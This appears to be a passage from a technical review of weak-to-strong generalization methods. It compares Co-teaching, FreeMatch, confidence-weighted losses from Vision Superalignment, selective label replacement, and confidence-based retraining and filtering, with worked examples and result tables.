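Co-teaching and FreeMatch both become stricter during training. FreeMatch raises its cutoff on the assumption that the learner's labels will improve, while Co-teaching keeps fewer examples because the labels won't improve and the network will eventually fit the bad ones.

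FreeMatch and Co-teaching also use different measures, because FreeMatch applies its cutoff to the student's confidence in its own prediction, while Co-teaching uses the student's loss on the given label. Suppose the weak label is "correct" and the student gives "incorrect" a probability of 0.98. FreeMatch admits the example, but Co-teaching would probably drop it because the loss is very high, at 3.9. If the student instead gives "correct" a probability of 0.55, the loss is only 0.6, so Co-teaching may keep an example that FreeMatch would skip.

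Co-teaching therefore suits fixed labels better, but only before the student has learned the supervisor's errors. To see why, take a supervisor with 70% accuracy and a student that agrees with 95% of its correct labels. The table shows what happens if one keeps the labels that the student agrees with:

| Supervisor's mistakes that the student copies | Labels kept | Right labels among those | Student's accuracy |
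|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 72.5% | 91.7% | 90.5% |
| 50% | 81.5% | 81.6% | 81.5% |
| 80% | 90.5% | 73.5% | 72.5% |

As the student copies more of the teacher's mistakes, more labels pass the threshold, but those labels are less accurate and make the student worse. Rising utilization is then a sign of decline, so a rule that treats it as progress would be wrong. Co-teaching guards against this by shrinking the share of labels it keeps during training, but the share may shrink too slowly for weak-to-strong training, where accuracy can start falling during the first pass through the data. Its second network may not help much either, since two copies of the same pretrained student are likely to learn the same errors.

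Standard remedies for noisy labels helped little in preliminary experiments by Burns and colleagues. Generalized cross-entropy, a noise-robust loss, did no better than ordinary cross-entropy. Adding random errors to the weak labels made them harder to imitate, especially early in training, but didn't improve the final student. Stronger weight decay, dropout and averaging the student's weights over time also brought no clear gain. This may be partly because these methods mainly discourage the student from memorizing noise, whereas a weak supervisor's errors follow patterns that depend on the question.

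### Weighting each example by the student's confidence

The confidence loss gives the student's own answer the same weight on every example in a batch. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, tried to improve on this by giving that answer more weight when the student is more confident. They replaced α with a weight β(x) for each image x:

$$\beta(x)=\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{CE}(f(x),\hat f(x))\big)}{\exp\big(\mathrm{CE}(f(x),\hat f(x))\big)+\exp\big(\mathrm{CE}(f(x),\hat f_w(x))\big)}$$

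Here f̂ is the student's hardened answer and f̂_w is the supervisor's. The formula becomes easier to read if p_s is the student's probability for its own top class and p_w is its probability for the supervisor's class. Each cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of one of these, so

$$\beta=\frac{p_w}{p_w+p_s}$$

As printed, this does the opposite of what the paper intends. When the two models agree, β is 0.5. When they disagree, β is at most 0.5 and falls as the student becomes more confident:

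| Student's probability for its own answer | Student's probability for the supervisor's answer | β as printed | β with the two models swapped in the numerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The printed version reinforces the student's answer most when it matches the supervisor's, even if both are wrong, and less when the student confidently disagrees. This may be a misprint that doesn't affect the experiments.

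In those experiments, image classifiers learned from weaker ones on CIFAR-100. In one pair, the supervisor had 66.85% accuracy and the student could reach 80.43% when trained on true labels. Under the supervisor, the student reached 73.32% with plain training, 74.48% with a version of the confidence loss by Burns and colleagues, and 74.67% with the adaptive version, a PGR of 58%. Across five pairs of networks that used only the supervisor's predictions, the adaptive weight added between 0.2 and 0.4 points to the existing confidence loss. Most of the benefit therefore came from mixing in the student's answer rather than from adjusting the weight to its confidence.

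### Predicting when the student is right

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses a trained predictor instead of the student's raw confidence to decide when the student uses its own answer. The predictor is a second output of the student, trained on school science questions from the ARC dataset with their true answers. The student's answer replaces the smoothed weak label only when the predictor's score exceeds 0.8.

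Smoothing makes each new label 90% the original weak label and 10% an average over the batch, with more weight on similar questions. If that average is 0.9, a weak label of 0.3 becomes 0.36. No label can move by more than 0.1, so nearly all the correction of confident mistakes has to come from the student's own answers.

The paper compares this method with several others, using a student with 14 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy on science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and everyday reasoning about a text (CosmosQA):

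| Supervisor | Task | Supervisor alone | Plain training | Confidence loss | *Vision Superalignment* loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 64.7% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 74.0% | 83.3% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 64.9% | 65.9% | 62.2% | 62.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 67.2% | 72.0% | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 83.8% | 88.1% | 89.5% | 89.6% | 90.6% |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 78.9% | 80.9% | 82.5% | 81.8% | 83.4% |
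| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 79.1% | 81.4% | 81.3% | 80.1% | 83.9% |

The selective method did best in all six comparisons. On BoolQ with the GPT-2 supervisor, plain training produced a student only one point better than its supervisor, so the student's answers were hardly more reliable where the two disagreed. Without the selective method, both losses that reinforce those answers produced students worse than the supervisor.

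With the GPT-2 supervisor, the adaptive loss from *Vision Superalignment* also did worse than plain training on all three tasks. That would fit the printed formula, which strengthens errors the student has already copied, but the results alone can't show that this caused the worse performance.

The extra training on ARC may explain much of the selective method's advantage. With the Qwen-1.8B supervisor, the method gained about 2.5 points over plain training on each task. A version that kept the ARC training but used only the original weak labels gained 1.9 points on SciQ, 1.7 on BoolQ and 0.9 on CosmosQA. Choosing and smoothing the labels therefore added 0.6, 0.8 and 1.6 points, which are useful gains but smaller than the full 2.5.

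A more serious problem is whether the predictor works on unfamiliar tasks. The paper measured how often it gave a higher score to a question the student answered correctly than to one it got wrong, where 50% is chance:

| Task | Predictor trained on the same task | Predictor trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 92.1% | 89.3% |
| CosmosQA | 88.0% | 79.9% |
| BoolQ | 85.1% | 79.0% |
| Winogrande (resolving ambiguous pronouns) | 73.4% | 63.6% |
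| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 69.3% | 47.7% |

The predictor transferred well from one set of science questions to another, but did slightly worse than chance on mathematics. Even when trained on mathematics, it reached only 69.3% there. The paper calls the overall transfer decent, which is fair for the three tasks where it tested the full method. But weak supervision matters most on hard tasks where nobody has reliable answers, and a predictor trained on other tasks is least trustworthy there.

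### Retraining on the examples the student finds clear

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies supervisors that have learned a misleading shortcut. One of its datasets, Waterbirds, shows waterbirds mostly in front of water and landbirds mostly in front of land. A classifier can do well by relying on the background, but it fails on the minority of birds in unusual places.

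In one analysis of a regression model, the minority makes up a share η_ℓ of the supervisor's training data and a share η_u of the data the supervisor labels for the student. When the supervisor and student represent the background very differently, the student's extra error grows with (η_u − η_ℓ)². If the shares are far enough apart, the student can do worse than its supervisor even with unlimited weak labels. In the accompanying image experiments, students of a biased supervisor generally improved on it less when the unlabeled data were more balanced.

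Their remedy uses the student's confidence once, after ordinary weak-to-strong training. They select the examples on which the student is most confident, anywhere from 20% to 100% of the data, and retrain the student on the weak labels of those examples. They use generalized cross-entropy, the noise-robust loss that hadn't helped Burns and colleagues:

$$L=\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}$$

Here p is the student's probability for the weak label. As q approaches 0, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. The two losses differ most when the student confidently disagrees with the label. If the student gives the weak label a probability of 0.02 in a two-class problem, ordinary cross-entropy pushes its raw score toward the label with a strength of 0.98, while the loss with q = 0.7 pushes with a strength of only 0.06. At a probability of 0.90, the pushes are nearly equal, at 0.10 and 0.09. The loss therefore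 weakens the push toward the label when the student confidently disagrees, but it doesn't push the student further toward its own answer.

The method beat ordinary weak-to-strong training in 67 of 70 comparisons. Average accuracy rose by a relative 4% to 12%, depending on the dataset. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose by 21%. When Liu and colleagues used all the examples instead of only the confident ones, average accuracy fell by about 3 to 5 percentage points, so the selection contributed to the improvement.

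When the supervisor was biased and the unlabeled data were balanced, the student's most confident examples came almost entirely from the majority group. Both models nearly always labeled these examples correctly. The selection worked by removing most of the minority examples, where a supervisor that follows the background is most likely to be wrong. At that point in training, higher confidence did go with more accurate labels, but the student retrained on very few of the minority examples it most needed to handle.

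The comparison also favours the method somewhat. Liu and colleagues tried up to 14 combinations of settings, and any validation data came from a balanced set with true labels. They also kept the pretrained networks frozen and trained only a classifier. A fully fine-tuned language model can learn its supervisor's errors more easily, and its confidence may be a worse guide to its accuracy.

### Filters that didn't help

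EleutherAI's confidence window, which skips examples the student is already sure of, had no clear advantage over plain training. One weakness is that once the student has copied a mistake and become confident in it, the window stops training on that example but doesn't undo the mistake.

The same paper also tested filters that don't depend on the student's changing confidence. Two of them used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict the weak labels from the pretrained student's internal activations. One probe used the 50 nearest examples and the other used logistic regression. Each filter dropped the 10% of examples on which its probe disagreed most strongly with the weak label, and the student was trained on the rest. A third filter, an existing method called TopoFilter, removed more than 10% on seven datasets.

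None of these filters consistently beat training on all the weak labels, although probe-based methods occasionally did better on individual datasets. Training the student on the probes' predictions instead of the weak labels also did poorly overall.

Part of the reason may be that dropping 10% of the labels can't remove many errors. If 30% of the labels are wrong and every dropped label is one of them, 22% of the remaining labels are still wrong. The probes also learned from the weak labels, so a systematic error that is easy to see in the activations would look like a good label. The idea may still have promise, because the Claude agents' four-signal method also relied heavily on how well labels fit the strong model's representations.

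Büyükbaş, Aptoula and colleagues (2026) ran into a related problem with a teacher that does follow the student. In *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Multi-Label Image Classification*, they adapted image classifiers to new kinds of images without true labels, using a teacher whose weights were an average of the student's. They too report a negative result for filtering pseudo-labels by confidence.

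Their paper also introduces a check for whether images move closer to the right class in the model's internal representation or the model is only reinforcing its own predictions. The check compares those predictions with class prototypes, which are typical internal representations of each class. The prototypes stay fixed throughout the adaptation, so they can't drift as the student becomes more confident. But the original model helps to build them, so its errors can still affect them.
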